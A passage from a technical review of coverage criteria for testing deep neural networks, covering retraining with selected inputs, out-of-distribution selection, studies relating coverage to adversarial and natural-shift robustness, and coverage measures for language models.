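Retraining did little when the new data resembled the old, because the network had already learned most of what they could teach. Label shift also left little to gain, which makes sense, as it brings no unfamiliar inputs. The largest gain was on adversarial digits. Half of that test set was adversarial, and LeNet-5 went from misreading nearly all of those images to reading most of them after training on 50 to 200 selected digits. (The attacks had targeted the network as it was before retraining. An attacker could make new images aimed at the retrained one, which is a harder test.)

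Coverage had only a small advantage over random selection. Averaged over all 30 settings, the gain was 4.39 points with neuron coverage, 4.29 with k-multisection coverage and 4.04 with random selection. More than half of the average gain with either coverage criterion came from two settings, adversarial digits and adversarial road images. K-multisection coverage was also much slower, taking about an hour on average to select 200 inputs in every setting of a dataset, compared with 0.06 seconds for random selection. A developer would probably do better to spend that hour labelling more random inputs.

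The advantage may not hold at larger budgets either. Zhang and colleagues repeated one film-review setting with 500 to 1,000 selected reviews. Random selection gained 4.5 points, while both coverage criteria lost between 0.1 and 0.2. This was a single setting, but the coverage criteria also fell in the overall rankings as the budget rose from 50 to 200.

### The losses on later Android apps

The drop of 23 to 28 points on the 2018 and 2019 apps is strange. It took the network from about 96% accuracy to around 70%. Retraining with likelihood-based surprise raised accuracy by 0.34 and 0.73 points on the same apps, so the losses don't apply to surprise in general. Its average gain over all 30 settings, 4.46 points, was the highest of any metric. Retraining with STD, a metric that selects a varied set of inputs and doesn't use surprise, also lowered accuracy by about 14 points on the later apps.

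On the 2019 apps, every input that distance-based surprise selected was an error. The reported averages match the runs that retrained on new data alone, so the network was retrained only on its own mistakes. With only two classes, malware and harmless, it could fit such data by reversing its usual answers. This explains at most part of the accuracy loss, because accuracy also fell when the old data was kept. Averaged over all the metrics, accuracy on the later apps fell by 2.3 points with new data alone and by 3.6 points with old and new data together.

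Whatever the cause, a developer who chose the selections that found the most errors would have ended up with the worst retraining data in the study.

### Treating familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently

Hu and colleagues found that the best way to choose inputs for retraining depends on what share of the new inputs is OOD. They compared six selection methods on images, with 192 comparisons for each mix of ID and OOD data. When all the new images were OOD, random selection came first in 90 comparisons and the next-best method came first in 47. When only 10% were OOD, random selection came first in 7, while two methods that pick the inputs the model is most uncertain about came first in about 70 each.

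Their explanation is that when most of the data are familiar, the network has already learned most of what they contain, so its uncertainty identifies what it hasn't learned. When most of the data are unfamiliar, its confidence is unreliable, and it learns more from a representative sample. Selecting by uncertainty also produced less balanced samples, with the number of images per class varying about twice as much as with random selection.

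Hu and colleagues built these findings into a method called DAT (distribution-aware test selection), which also appeared among the metrics in Zhang and colleagues' study. It works as follows:

1. An Outlier Exposure detector gives each new input a score between 0 and 1, and the method treats inputs with a score above δ as OOD.
2. The method divides the labelling budget between the two groups, with a cap on the ID share.
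3. From the ID group, it selects the inputs that DeepGini rates as most uncertain.
4. From the OOD group, it draws 1,000 random samples and keeps the one whose predicted labels best match the mix of labels that the network predicts for the test data.
5. People label the selected inputs, and developers retrain the network on old and new data together.

The cap in step 2 is also δ. If n is the labelling budget and s the share of new inputs that the detector considers ID, the rule appears to be:

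number of ID inputs selected = n × min(s, δ)

(The printed algorithm leaves n out of one case, which must be a mistake.) With 1,000 labels, an even mix and a δ of 0.3, the method selects 300 ID inputs and 700 OOD inputs.

Hu and colleagues used 0.3 for CIFAR-10, 0.1 for clothing and 0.01 for digits, having found by experiment that low values worked better. With a δ of 0.01, no more than 10 of 1,000 selected digits can come from the ID group. "Distribution-aware" retraining therefore means nearly the opposite of what it meant for Berend, who used the detector to keep OOD errors out. (A cut-off as low as 0.01 must also put many ordinary digits in the OOD group, so the method comes close to random selection with balanced classes.)

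On images, DAT ranked first in an average of 61 of the 192 comparisons for each mix, and the runner-up in 26. DAT's lead was much smaller when all the images were OOD, with 66 first places to random selection's 51. When Hu and colleagues removed the detector and used step 4 for all inputs, DAT's average fell from 61 to 49. Most of the method's success seems to come from choosing a sample with balanced labels, and the rest from separating ID from OOD inputs.

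They also tested DAT on natural shifts. One dataset contained wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, in 182 categories, and the new photographs came from cameras that had supplied no training data. DAT raised accuracy on these by about 9 points more than the three uncertainty-based methods, but only 1.6 points more than random selection. The team used 20,000 photographs from the new cameras to train the detector, twice the 10,000 from which DAT then selected. On newsgroup messages about new topics, DAT beat random selection by 4.75 points.

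Zhang and colleagues' later comparison is less favourable to DAT. It gained 4.01 points on average in classification, less than k-multisection coverage, which doesn't use OOD scores. Half the inputs in their shifted test sets were OOD, and the budgets were at most 200 labels. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that DAT has its clearest advantage when at least 70% of the data are OOD, so the two studies don't really conflict. But a developer would need a fairly good idea of how much of the data is OOD before choosing DAT.

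### When OOD data should help

OOD data are worth adding when the network will meet similar inputs in use and someone can give them correct labels. If p is the share of future inputs that are shifted, then:

change in overall accuracy = p × (gain on shifted inputs) − (1 − p) × (loss on ordinary inputs)

This formula can be applied to Hu and colleagues' averages for entirely OOD data. Retraining on new data alone gained 29.7 points on shifted inputs and lost 27.4 on ordinary ones, so it gives a net gain only if p, the share of future inputs that are shifted, exceeds 48%. Mixing old and new data gained 25.9 points and lost almost nothing, so it gives a net gain at practically any p above zero. New data alone is better only when p exceeds about 88%, for example when a camera moves permanently to a new site.

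Under the same formula, a black rectangle over the road is poor training material even if the network learns to handle it, because p is close to zero for that kind of input. Drivers will almost never benefit from any gain, and the same labelling effort could have gone into photographs taken in fog.

*OoDAnalyzer* (2020), which describes a tool for inspecting OOD images, gives a good example of both conditions being met. An expert used the tool to study a classifier for cats, dogs, wolves and tigers. The classifier misclassified huskies as wolves and striped tabby cats as tigers, and it often got light-coloured dogs and dark-coloured cats wrong. The expert traced these errors to kinds of animals that were missing or rare in the training data. The team then added 48 light-coloured dogs, 44 dark-coloured cats, 400 huskies, 400 tabby cats and 51 cartoon images, and retrained the network.

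The huskies were OOD for this classifier, but they belonged to its task, and anyone who knows dogs could label them. Filtering out every error above the OOD threshold would have excluded the examples the network most needed. The main weakness of using the threshold to decide which errors are relevant is that it flags inputs the training data did not cover, and developers should add some of those inputs to the training data.

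The condition about labels is harder to meet with generated images. Retraining on the readable but mislabelled digits that Riccio and Tonella found would teach the network to make mistakes. The driving scenes that had turned completely white have no correct label. If a developer adds hundreds of these identical images with their original steering angles, ordinary training with squared error will push the network's output towards the average of those angles, and it would then steer without any sign of uncertainty when the road isn't visible.

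Developers can still use such images without giving them ordinary labels. They can add a new output for "camera failure", or use the images in Outlier Exposure so that the network learns to be unsure about them. The evidence on side effects is mixed. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical study on robustness of DNNs with out-of-distribution awareness*, found that making networks aware of OOD data seldom reduced their accuracy on the training or test sets, and made them more robust to adversarial attacks and noisy inputs. However, Li, Lu and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy on images with a changed appearance, so a developer who tries this should test the network on such images afterwards.

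## Does higher coverage go with greater measured robustness?

Studies of adversarial robustness have found little or no relationship between a test suite's coverage and the network's robustness. Very few studies have examined whether coverage is related to robustness under natural shift. The clearest positive result comes from a measure of how well the training data, rather than the tests, exercise each neuron.

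### Measures of robustness

The **Lipschitz constant** limits how far a network's output can move when its input changes by a given amount. It depends only on the weights. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) handle a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives every number from the previous layer, by adding up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights and taking the largest total.

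In Huang and colleagues' small example network, the three neurons have weights of 4 and 1, 0 and −2, and −1 and 1. Ignoring signs, the weights add up to 5, 2 and 2, and the layer's constant is the largest total, 5. If neither input changes by more than 0.1, no activation can change by more than 0.5. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a constant for the whole network. A low constant is a sign of robustness, but a network with a high one may also be robust, because the product assumes that a single change has the largest possible effect in every layer at once.

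The **CLEVER score** estimates how large a change to a particular input must be before the network's label can change, so a higher score means a more robust network. Roughly, it divides the predicted label's lead over a rival by the steepest rate at which nearby changes can reduce that lead. If the lead is 3 and the steepest rate is 6 per unit of change, any change smaller than 0.5 should not change the label. The method estimates the steepest rate by sampling points near the input, so the score is not a guarantee.

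The **success rate of an attack**, the share of attacked images that the network gets wrong, is a more direct measure. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, without changing any pixel by more than a set amount in total. A low success rate can mean that the network is robust or that the attack is weak.

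These three measures all concern adversarial robustness. For robustness to shift, researchers measure **accuracy on corrupted or differently sourced data**. Networks that do well on ordinary images tend to do well on shifted ones too, so *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) corrects for this:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy under shift expected from ordinary accuracy

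A model's expected accuracy under a shift comes from a line fitted to standard models. If standard models with 90% ordinary accuracy typically score 80% under the shift, a model with the same ordinary accuracy that scores 83% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

A network can get a perfect adversarial robustness score and still be useless. For example, a network that labels every image "cat" has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so no attack can change its output.

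### One test suite and a hundred networks

Dong and colleagues trained 25 networks to classify digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. They attacked each network with three methods and retrained a separate copy on the inputs each attack produced, giving 100 networks in all. They then calculated 25 metrics, including eight coverage scores, the Lipschitz constant and CLEVER. The experiment took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

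To compare two metrics, they used Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of networks and asks whether both metrics put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Neuron coverage correlated negatively with CLEVER (−0.16 to −0.29). Ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage had the higher CLEVER score in only about 36–42% of pairs of networks. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage and likelihood-based surprise also correlated negatively with CLEVER, while strong neuron activation coverage had a weak positive correlation. No other criterion had a positive correlation on either dataset.

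Dong and colleagues measured coverage with each dataset's standard test set, so they were comparing different networks on the same tests. Their result therefore does not show that raising coverage makes a network fragile. The study also did not examine which of two test suites is better for a given network, which is what a tester usually wants to know.

A network's design also affects both its coverage and its measured robustness. Usman and colleagues found that the same 10,000 digits cover very different shares of LeNet-1 and LeNet-5. That difference may be unrelated to robustness. Dong and colleagues report that some correlations differed between the LeNets, VGGs, ResNets and GoogLeNets they studied, with GoogLeNets often showing the opposite of the others. Their 100 networks include four closely related versions of each design, so they aren't independent, and the tests probably overstate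 the statistical significance of the results.

A second analysis asks something closer to the tester's question. Dong and colleagues added the adversarial images to the test set, measured the gain in coverage, and compared it with the change in robustness after retraining. They found no correlation for any criterion, with one exception: on CIFAR-10, larger gains in top-k coverage went with smaller gains in CLEVER. (Read literally, their definition subtracts the new coverage from the old, which would reverse the sign of this result. That is probably a slip in the wording.)

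Here the test suites varied in size because they included only the adversarial images that succeeded. One of the attacks succeeded on 89% of images for the LeNet digit classifiers but only 25% for the VGG ones. Networks that were easier to attack therefore got larger suites, and probably larger gains in coverage for that reason alone.

On CIFAR-10, the best predictor of a gain in CLEVER was how much of its original accuracy a network kept through retraining, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.7.

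### Raising coverage on one network

Yan and colleagues changed the training data of eight networks while keeping each network's design fixed. The networks classified digits, CIFAR-10 photographs or house numbers. For each network, they generated a large set of adversarial images, picked the 250 that raised coverage the most, and added them to the training set. They repeated this ten times and retrained the network on each new training set. If coverage worked as it does in software, each retrained network should have been more robust than the one before.

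None of the 11 quality metrics improved steadily. Their rank correlations with the 12 coverage scores, 132 in all, were between −0.4 and 0.4. The correlations for attack success rate were between −0.2 and 0.2.

Coverage and the amount of training data rose together in this experiment, so it can't separate their effects. This would matter more if robustness had improved, because the extra data might have been the cause. A bigger worry is that the experiment had little chance of finding an effect. The original training digits already gave LeNet-1 full neuron coverage at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, and several other scores started above 98%. The 2,500 added images were also only about 4% of the digit training set.

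Yan and colleagues also compared two ways of retraining. One used images from a coverage-guided search, and the other used PGD attacks made afresh during training, which is known as adversarial training. The table shows accuracy afterwards for four of the eight networks:

| Accuracy after retraining (%) | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided images | Images under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, coverage-guided | 98.7 | 91.0 | 0 |
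| LeNet-5, adversarial | 97.0 | 90.1 | 30.5 |
| ResNet-20, coverage-guided | 75.4 | 60.5 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-20, adversarial | 86.7 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| VGG-16, coverage-guided | 10.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| VGG-16, adversarial | 87.8 | 55.9 | 40.9 |
| House numbers, coverage-guided | 94.0 | 83.0 | 0 |
| House numbers, adversarial | 85.8 | 71.3 | 46.6 |

Yan and colleagues retrained eight networks on images from a coverage-guided search. The retrained networks had almost no resistance to PGD, but seven of them did 1 to 7 points better than before on altered images from the search. The search uses changes such as rotation and blur, so those gains look more like robustness to corruption than adversarial robustness. Yan and colleagues did not also retrain networks on rotated and blurred images chosen without regard to coverage, so the gains may have nothing to do with coverage.

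The eighth network, VGG-16, failed to train. Its accuracy on photographs fell from 93% to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Its measured accuracy under attack rose by 8.8 points, presumably because the attack could not make a network that was already guessing any worse.

In another test, Yan and colleagues limited how much an attack could change coverage. The attack still succeeded on almost every image for every network. An attacker therefore doesn't need to reach uncovered parts of the network, and full coverage by a test suite is not evidence that attacks will fail.

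### Comparing errors that do and don't raise coverage

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study with a larger network, ResNet-56, and a fourth dataset, of satellite images. They also found that quality did not rise steadily with coverage.

Their most useful addition was to compare errors that raised coverage with errors that left it unchanged. They generated the errors by altering training images at random and keeping the ones that the current network misclassified. They then retrained the network on one group or the other, generated new errors for the retrained network, and repeated the process.

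None of the 11 quality metrics differed significantly between the two groups, although the errors that raised coverage should have made better training data if coverage mattered. The p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05 before calling a difference significant. Both groups came from the same generator and contained only errors, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of coverage than the earlier experiments did.

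This result isn't conclusive, though. Yang and colleagues do not say whether the two groups were the same size. When a coverage score is near its maximum, few images can raise it, so the coverage-raising group was probably smaller. If that group did equally well with fewer images, that would count slightly in favour of coverage. A p-value of 0.079 is also compatible with a modest real difference.

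The replication casts doubt on one of Yan and colleagues' explanations. They suggested that adversarial training fails on coverage-guided images because the search rotates and blurs images, which PGD cannot do. Yang and colleagues restricted the search to changes in pixel values, such as brightness and noise, and adversarial training helped no more than it did with rotation and blur. The size of the changes might explain the failure, since Yan and colleagues found that the search altered pixels 3 to 100 times as much as PGD did.

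| | Comparison | Same number of inputs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, fixed suite | 100 networks, one test set per dataset | Yes | Neuron coverage and CLEVER: −0.16 to −0.29 |
| Dong and colleagues, retraining | Test sets enlarged with adversarial images | No | No positive correlation |
| Yan and colleagues | 11 training sets per network | No | All correlations between −0.4 and 0.4 |
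| Yang and colleagues | Errors that raise coverage and errors that don't | Not stated | No significant difference |

The studies agree that higher coverage does not reliably bring more adversarial robustness. Harel-Canada and colleagues' mostly weak correlations between coverage and attack success are consistent with this. Because each design has a different weakness, the agreement is more convincing than any single result. But the networks were small image classifiers, and only one comparison is known to have kept the number of inputs fixed.

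The lack of a relationship may be due to how neurons respond to different classes. *NCCR* (2025) recorded the activations produced by 1,000 images and found that images of the same class activated much the same neurons, while images of other classes activated different ones. It argues that blindly increasing neuron coverage is therefore unreasonable, and proposes measuring robustness by how much coverage changes instead of how high it is.

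Coverage can still reflect what a test suite contains. *NPC* (2022) added increasing numbers of errors to test suites for the same network. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose with the number of natural errors (unaltered inputs that the network gets wrong), but they tracked adversarial examples less well. This result concerns the test suite rather than the network's robustness, since the same suite could be run on either a robust network or a fragile one.

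### Corrupted images

Robustness to adversarial attacks is a poor measure of robustness to fog or a dirty lens. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) used a more relevant test, retraining person-detection networks with and without coverage guidance and measuring their performance on ordinary, adversarial and corrupted images. Coverage guidance did not significantly improve performance on any of the three.

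Most of the retrained detectors had lower neuron coverage than the original and some had higher coverage, but these changes did not track the changes in robustness. The corruptions were artificial, so this is evidence only about robustness to synthetic shift. Still, this discouraging result is the most direct evidence on whether a coverage tool will help a detector cope with bad weather.

### Neuron Activation Coverage

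Other researchers study how well the training data cover the network. *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization* (2021) proposes training a network so that its training images, and altered copies of them, activate as many neurons as possible. The idea is that a neuron that stayed inactive in training may cause an error when an unfamiliar input activates it.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, developed this into a measure, usually known as NAC. It works as follows:

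1. For each input, multiply the neuron's activation z by a gradient g, which measures how strongly the neuron affects the network's confidence. (Formally, g is the rate at which z changes the gap between the predicted probabilities and a uniform guess.)
2. Squeeze the product into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the neuron's state, s = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × z × g)), where α is a setting.
3. Run training images through the network and record how densely their states fall at each point in that range.
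4. Choose a density r that counts as full coverage, and score each state:

coverage of s = min(density at s, r) / r

Suppose a neuron's range is divided into four equal intervals containing 50%, 40%, 10% and 0% of its training states. Dividing each share by the 25% expected from an even spread gives densities of 2, 1.6, 0.4 and 0. If r is 1, the intervals score 1, 1, 0.4 and 0. A rule that only checked whether each interval contained any data would give the third interval a score of 1.

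Liu and colleagues judge an input by averaging the coverage scores of the states it produces across all neurons. A low average suggests that the input is OOD. To judge a network, they average the scores over all intervals and all neurons. The neuron in the example would contribute 0.6 to this average.

Neither score involves a test suite. A coverage-guided tester looks for inputs that reach rare states, whereas Liu and colleagues treat a network as safer if few of its states are rare on its training data.

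The measure did well as an OOD detector. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, it missed 18.3% of OOD images for CIFAR-10 and 40.1% for CIFAR-100. The best of 21 other detectors missed 24.3% and 50.7%. The OOD images were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, which are fairly easy to tell from CIFAR's animals and vehicles. The measure was less reliable on individual sets. For CIFAR-100, it missed 73.6% of the scenes, while another detector missed 53.6%.

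Much of this success comes from the gradient in step 1. In one layer of an ImageNet network, Liu and colleagues found that the measure missed 16.6% of OOD images with the gradient and 35.7% with the plain activations that ordinary coverage criteria use. The gradient reflects the network's confidence, so the result only partly supports coverage.

### Predicting accuracy under natural shift

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the network-level score predicts accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of image. They used four datasets, each with images from several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects. They trained a network on all but one domain and tested it on the remaining one. Every 300 training steps, they saved a copy of the network and calculated its coverage score. They ranked the copies by score and by accuracy on the new domain.

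Developers usually choose between such copies by validation accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. The table compares the two methods' results, averaged over the four datasets. The last column shows the accuracy of the best copy, which a developer could identify only by testing on the new domain.

| | Rank correlation, NAC | Rank correlation, validation accuracy | Accuracy of copy chosen by NAC (%) | Accuracy of copy chosen by validation (%) | Best copy (%) |
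|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 62.5 | 61.8 | 64.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 70.7 |
| ViT-t16 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 63.5 |
| ViT-b16 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 76.2 |

(The last two are vision transformers, a newer design than the ResNets.)

The correlation with NAC was positive in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, but ranged from 0.20 to 0.99. In practice the advantage is small. Choosing by NAC raised accuracy on the new domain by 0.2 to 1.1 points, roughly 7% to 34% of the gap between choosing by validation accuracy and making the best possible choice.

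The positive correlations are less impressive than they look, because all the copies in a comparison come from one training run. A network that has trained for only 300 steps is likely to be worse at nearly everything, so anything that tends to rise during training would correlate with accuracy on new domains. The fair test is whether NAC gives a developer useful information beyond validation accuracy, and it seems to give a little. This experiment doesn't test whether NAC can rank finished networks of different designs, as Dong and colleagues tried to do with test coverage.

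### A 2026 framework based on connections

In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) measure how much each connection between neurons contributes to the neuron it feeds into. If neuron j has activation a(j) and the weight from it to neuron i is w(i, j), the contribution is w(i, j) × a(j). They mark the contribution as significant if its size exceeds a threshold based on the sum of all contributions to neuron i. For each class, they record how often each connection is significant.

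(The printed rule doesn't ignore the sign of that sum. If the sum is negative, every connection to the neuron counts as significant, even one that contributes nothing. This may be a misprint, but if the code works the same way, the measure partly records which neurons have negative sums.)

To compare two classes, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If a connection is significant for a share p of one class and q of another, it contributes:

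p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

A robust network is expected to use clearly different connections for different classes, and so to have a high average divergence. One check used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, so they could only memorise their training images. For InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, the average divergence was 0.008 before training, 0.012 after training on shuffled labels and 0.365 after normal training.

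The divergence fell under shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, it was 0.064 for InceptionV3. It fell from 0.227 to 0.078 for ResNet-50 and from 0.121 to 0.034 for a vision transformer. ImageNet-R has only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so part of the change may come from averaging over different classes. The divergence also fell, from 0.282 to 0.193, for a small CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same classes that was meant to resemble the original.

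Khaitan and Banerjee also tried measures based on activations alone, and these failed the memorisation check. One was the energy distance, which here is the average distance between the activations of images from two different classes:

| Average distance between classes | Before training | Shuffled labels | Normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 13.6 | 29.6 | 15.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 21.1 | not trained | 13.7 |
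| Vision transformer | 30.9 | not trained | 24.3 |

By this measure, the network that had memorised random labels separated the classes best, and normal training made two of the three networks worse at separating them. A measure comparing the networks' output probabilities was also inconsistent, rising with training for InceptionV3 and ResNet-50 but falling for the vision transformer.

Scale is part of the problem, because training can shrink or stretch all the activations in a layer. For the vision transformer, the average distance within a class fell from 28.1 to 18.1, a larger drop than in the distance between classes. When one distance is divided by the other, the trained network ranks ahead for the transformer and ResNet-50, but not for InceptionV3. Distance-based surprise adequacy makes a similar correction, which is a good reason not to replace it with raw distance.

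The framework so far covers only fully connected layers, and in these ImageNet networks only the last layer is fully connected. Its main results compare divergence across datasets but don't compare it with accuracy. We'd expect lower divergence on drawings if the networks classify them less accurately, but three networks are too few to show that a network with higher divergence will lose less accuracy.

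### Who has tested coverage against natural shift?

Guo and colleagues survey how researchers have evaluated coverage criteria. Three of the studies they list relate coverage to robustness. One correlates the two, another tracks robustness as developers add inputs that raise coverage, and the third does both. None of the evaluation methods in the survey's list measures accuracy under natural shift.

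Liu and colleagues' study appears to be the only one that correlates a coverage measure with accuracy under natural shift, and it measures the coverage of training data. There seems to be no such study for the coverage of test suites. Zhang and colleagues came closest with retraining experiments in which selection by coverage did little better than random selection, but they did not compare suites with a range of coverage scores.

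A proper experiment wouldn't need unusual resources. One suitable dataset is iWildCam, which Liu and colleagues used for a smaller check and which has 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 camera sites. The experiment could go like this:

1. Divide the camera sites into three groups, one for training the original network, one for building test suites and one for the final measurement. Nobody uses the last group to choose settings.
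2. Draw about 85 suites from the second group, with the same number of photographs and the same mix of species but a wide range of coverage. That many suites would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.
3. Retrain a fresh copy of the original network on each suite together with the old training data. Repeat this with several random seeds, because two runs on identical data can differ.
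4. Measure accuracy at the original sites and at the unseen ones, and the success rate of attacks, and report them separately.
5. Check whether coverage predicts effective robustness at the unseen sites once the suite's number of errors and average OOD score are known.

The last step matters because a suite full of night photographs may have high coverage and also improve accuracy at dark sites simply because the photographs were taken at night. If coverage predicts nothing beyond what the OOD score does, a developer could use the OOD detector alone.

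## Do coverage criteria work for large language models?

Coverage criteria measure the variety of a test suite fairly well, but most of them barely distinguish text that causes errors from harmless variations of the same text. A newer criterion, built for safety testing, is better at filtering out irrelevant prompts, but it may miss kinds of harm that its designers did not include.

### What changes from an image classifier

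A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Each neuron has a separate activation for every token, so a tester has to choose which activations to use when measuring coverage. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses those at the last token of the prompt, because only that token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts a neuron as covered if its activation passes a threshold at any token while the model writes its answer. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) averages each neuron's activations over all input tokens.

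These choices can give opposite results. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on one of ten tokens and 0 on the rest, and the threshold is 0.75. The LeCov rule would count the neuron as covered. Averaging gives 0.5, which leaves it uncovered. The last-token rule counts it as covered only if the 5 falls on the last token. The LeCov rule also saturates easily. Test suites of 1,000 altered questions covered between 83% and 99.6% of the neurons.

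Errors are also harder to define. A classifier is wrong when its answer doesn't match the label, but a question can be answered correctly in many different words. Xie and colleagues used other models as judges, one for truthfulness and one for toxicity. These judges can be wrong, and they may also be affected by distribution shift. For example, the truthfulness judge came from the TruthfulQA benchmark, but the team also applied it to two other sets of questions.

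Altering text without changing the correct answer is also difficult. The LeCov search deletes and swaps words at random, while Ren and colleagues avoid swaps because they can change the meaning, for example by turning "a man with a telescope" into "a telescope with a man".

Some criteria also require the training data. Boundary and k-multisection coverage need each neuron's range on that data, and surprise adequacy needs the activations themselves. Outsiders seldom have a large model's training data, and using all of it would be impractical anyway. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the activations from 8,000 prompts, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data. Ranges take up much less space, at two numbers per neuron, but finding them would still require running the whole training set through the model. The team therefore ruled out these criteria and kept five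 that can be computed without training data, including neuron coverage, top-k coverage and Neural Coverage.

The threshold for neuron coverage had to be chosen by hand for each model. It was set to 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 50 for four models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. Because the thresholds differ, we can't use the scores to tell which model a test suite exercised more thoroughly.

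Zhou and colleagues then tested whether coverage responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it should refuse. They replaced 500 of 1,500 ordinary prompts with jailbreaks. Neuron coverage rose by 5% to 18% in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, but changed by no more than 2% in the layers that process each token separately. Replacing the 500 prompts with paraphrases of others in the suite lowered coverage in the attention layers by 2% to 5%.

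All the suites were the same size, so the comparison is fair. But coverage also rose on the two of the four models that had no safety training, so the increase may come from the strange wording of jailbreaks as much as from any dangerous behaviour they cause.

### Do errors add coverage, or does any new text?

Ren and colleagues studied this question using six models with between 12 million and 7 billion parameters: BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5. Four of the six tasks were classification (sorting news by topic, judging film reviews, spotting duplicate questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and the other two were translation and summarisation.

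The team tested neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage, two versions of Neural Coverage, and causality-aware coverage, which estimates how many connections between neurons show a causal effect. They fine-tuned each model on its task and took the neurons' activation ranges from the task's training set. This makes range-based criteria practical to compute, but the ranges don't describe how neurons behave on the much larger body of text that the model originally learned from.

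The classification experiments started with 5,000 inputs that the model classified correctly. They then added either 5,000 adversarial copies, with small changes that made the model wrong, or 5,000 noisy copies, with changes that left its answer the same. In one example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" didn't change the answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did.

Averaged over all the criteria and model types in the paper's table, coverage rose by 4.6 percentage points with the noisy copies and 4.8 points with the adversarial ones. The paper gives the difference between these gains as 0.28% in one place and 0.32% in others, while the table implies 0.23 points. Some of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to be very useful. About 95% of the gain came from adding altered text of any kind.

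This is stronger evidence than most of the image studies offer, because the two groups were the same size and differed mainly in whether the model was wrong. It supports the suspicion that earlier researchers mistook the effect of adding new inputs for an effect of adding errors.

The boundary scores show how much the number of inputs matters. The 5,000 classification inputs scored 45% to 50% before the team added any altered text. Chance alone would produce 50% if the team had set the ranges with only 5,000 training inputs, by the same reasoning that predicts a score of about 14% for the MNIST test set. It would produce 67% for 10,000 test inputs, and the average score after the team added the adversarial copies was also 67%. The match is partly luck, since altered copies are not independent draws.

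Two other findings from image classifiers also held for language models. Neuron coverage saturated at low thresholds, reaching 100% for BERT at a threshold of 0.25. The original version of Neural Coverage fell when the team added adversarial copies, as one would expect from Kim and colleagues' critique.

### Measuring variety

Coverage did better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original inputs with 5,000 altered copies of a small subset, and with a larger set of such copies. They expected the originals to score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. By their count, this order held in 44 of 55 cases (the paper gives the total as 56, but its tables add up to 55). Neural Coverage gave the expected order in only 4 of 10 cases, and the other criteria in 40 of 45.

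This contradicts Yuan and colleagues' result for photographs, where Neural Coverage correctly ranked the varied originals above noisy copies, but k-multisection coverage rose more for the copies. On LLaMA, k-multisection coverage with 100 sections was 87.5% for the original texts and 77.8% for the same number of copies. Averaging over tokens may explain part of the difference between the two results, because changing one word in a 20-word sentence leaves most of the tokens unchanged, whereas noise in a photograph can affect every pixel.

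The team also compared 2,500 inputs from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. On LLaMA, for example, boundary coverage was 33% for 5,000 inputs from one class and 45% for the same number from two. Coverage therefore depends partly on the content of the inputs, but a tester who already has labels can check the balance of classes by counting them.

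### Guiding a search for errors

Ren and colleagues also ran a coverage-guided search that generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 seeds, using synonyms, changes of tense and repetition.

| Guidance for the search | Errors among 10,000 texts | Extra time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random alteration) | 1,589 | not reported |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 |
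| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 |

The 15 extra errors from neuron coverage could easily be due to chance. Using all three criteria raised the error rate by 4.56 percentage points, which is a real gain, but randomly altering about 2,900 more texts could produce the same 456 extra errors. If the model can process 11 texts a second, as a small classifier probably can with ease, running those texts takes no longer than the coverage calculations.

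For translation and summarisation, the team measured the drop in BLEU score, which reflects how closely the output's wording matches a reference text. The score fell by 7.1% with random alteration and by 10.7% with all three criteria, but the coverage calculations took over two hours.

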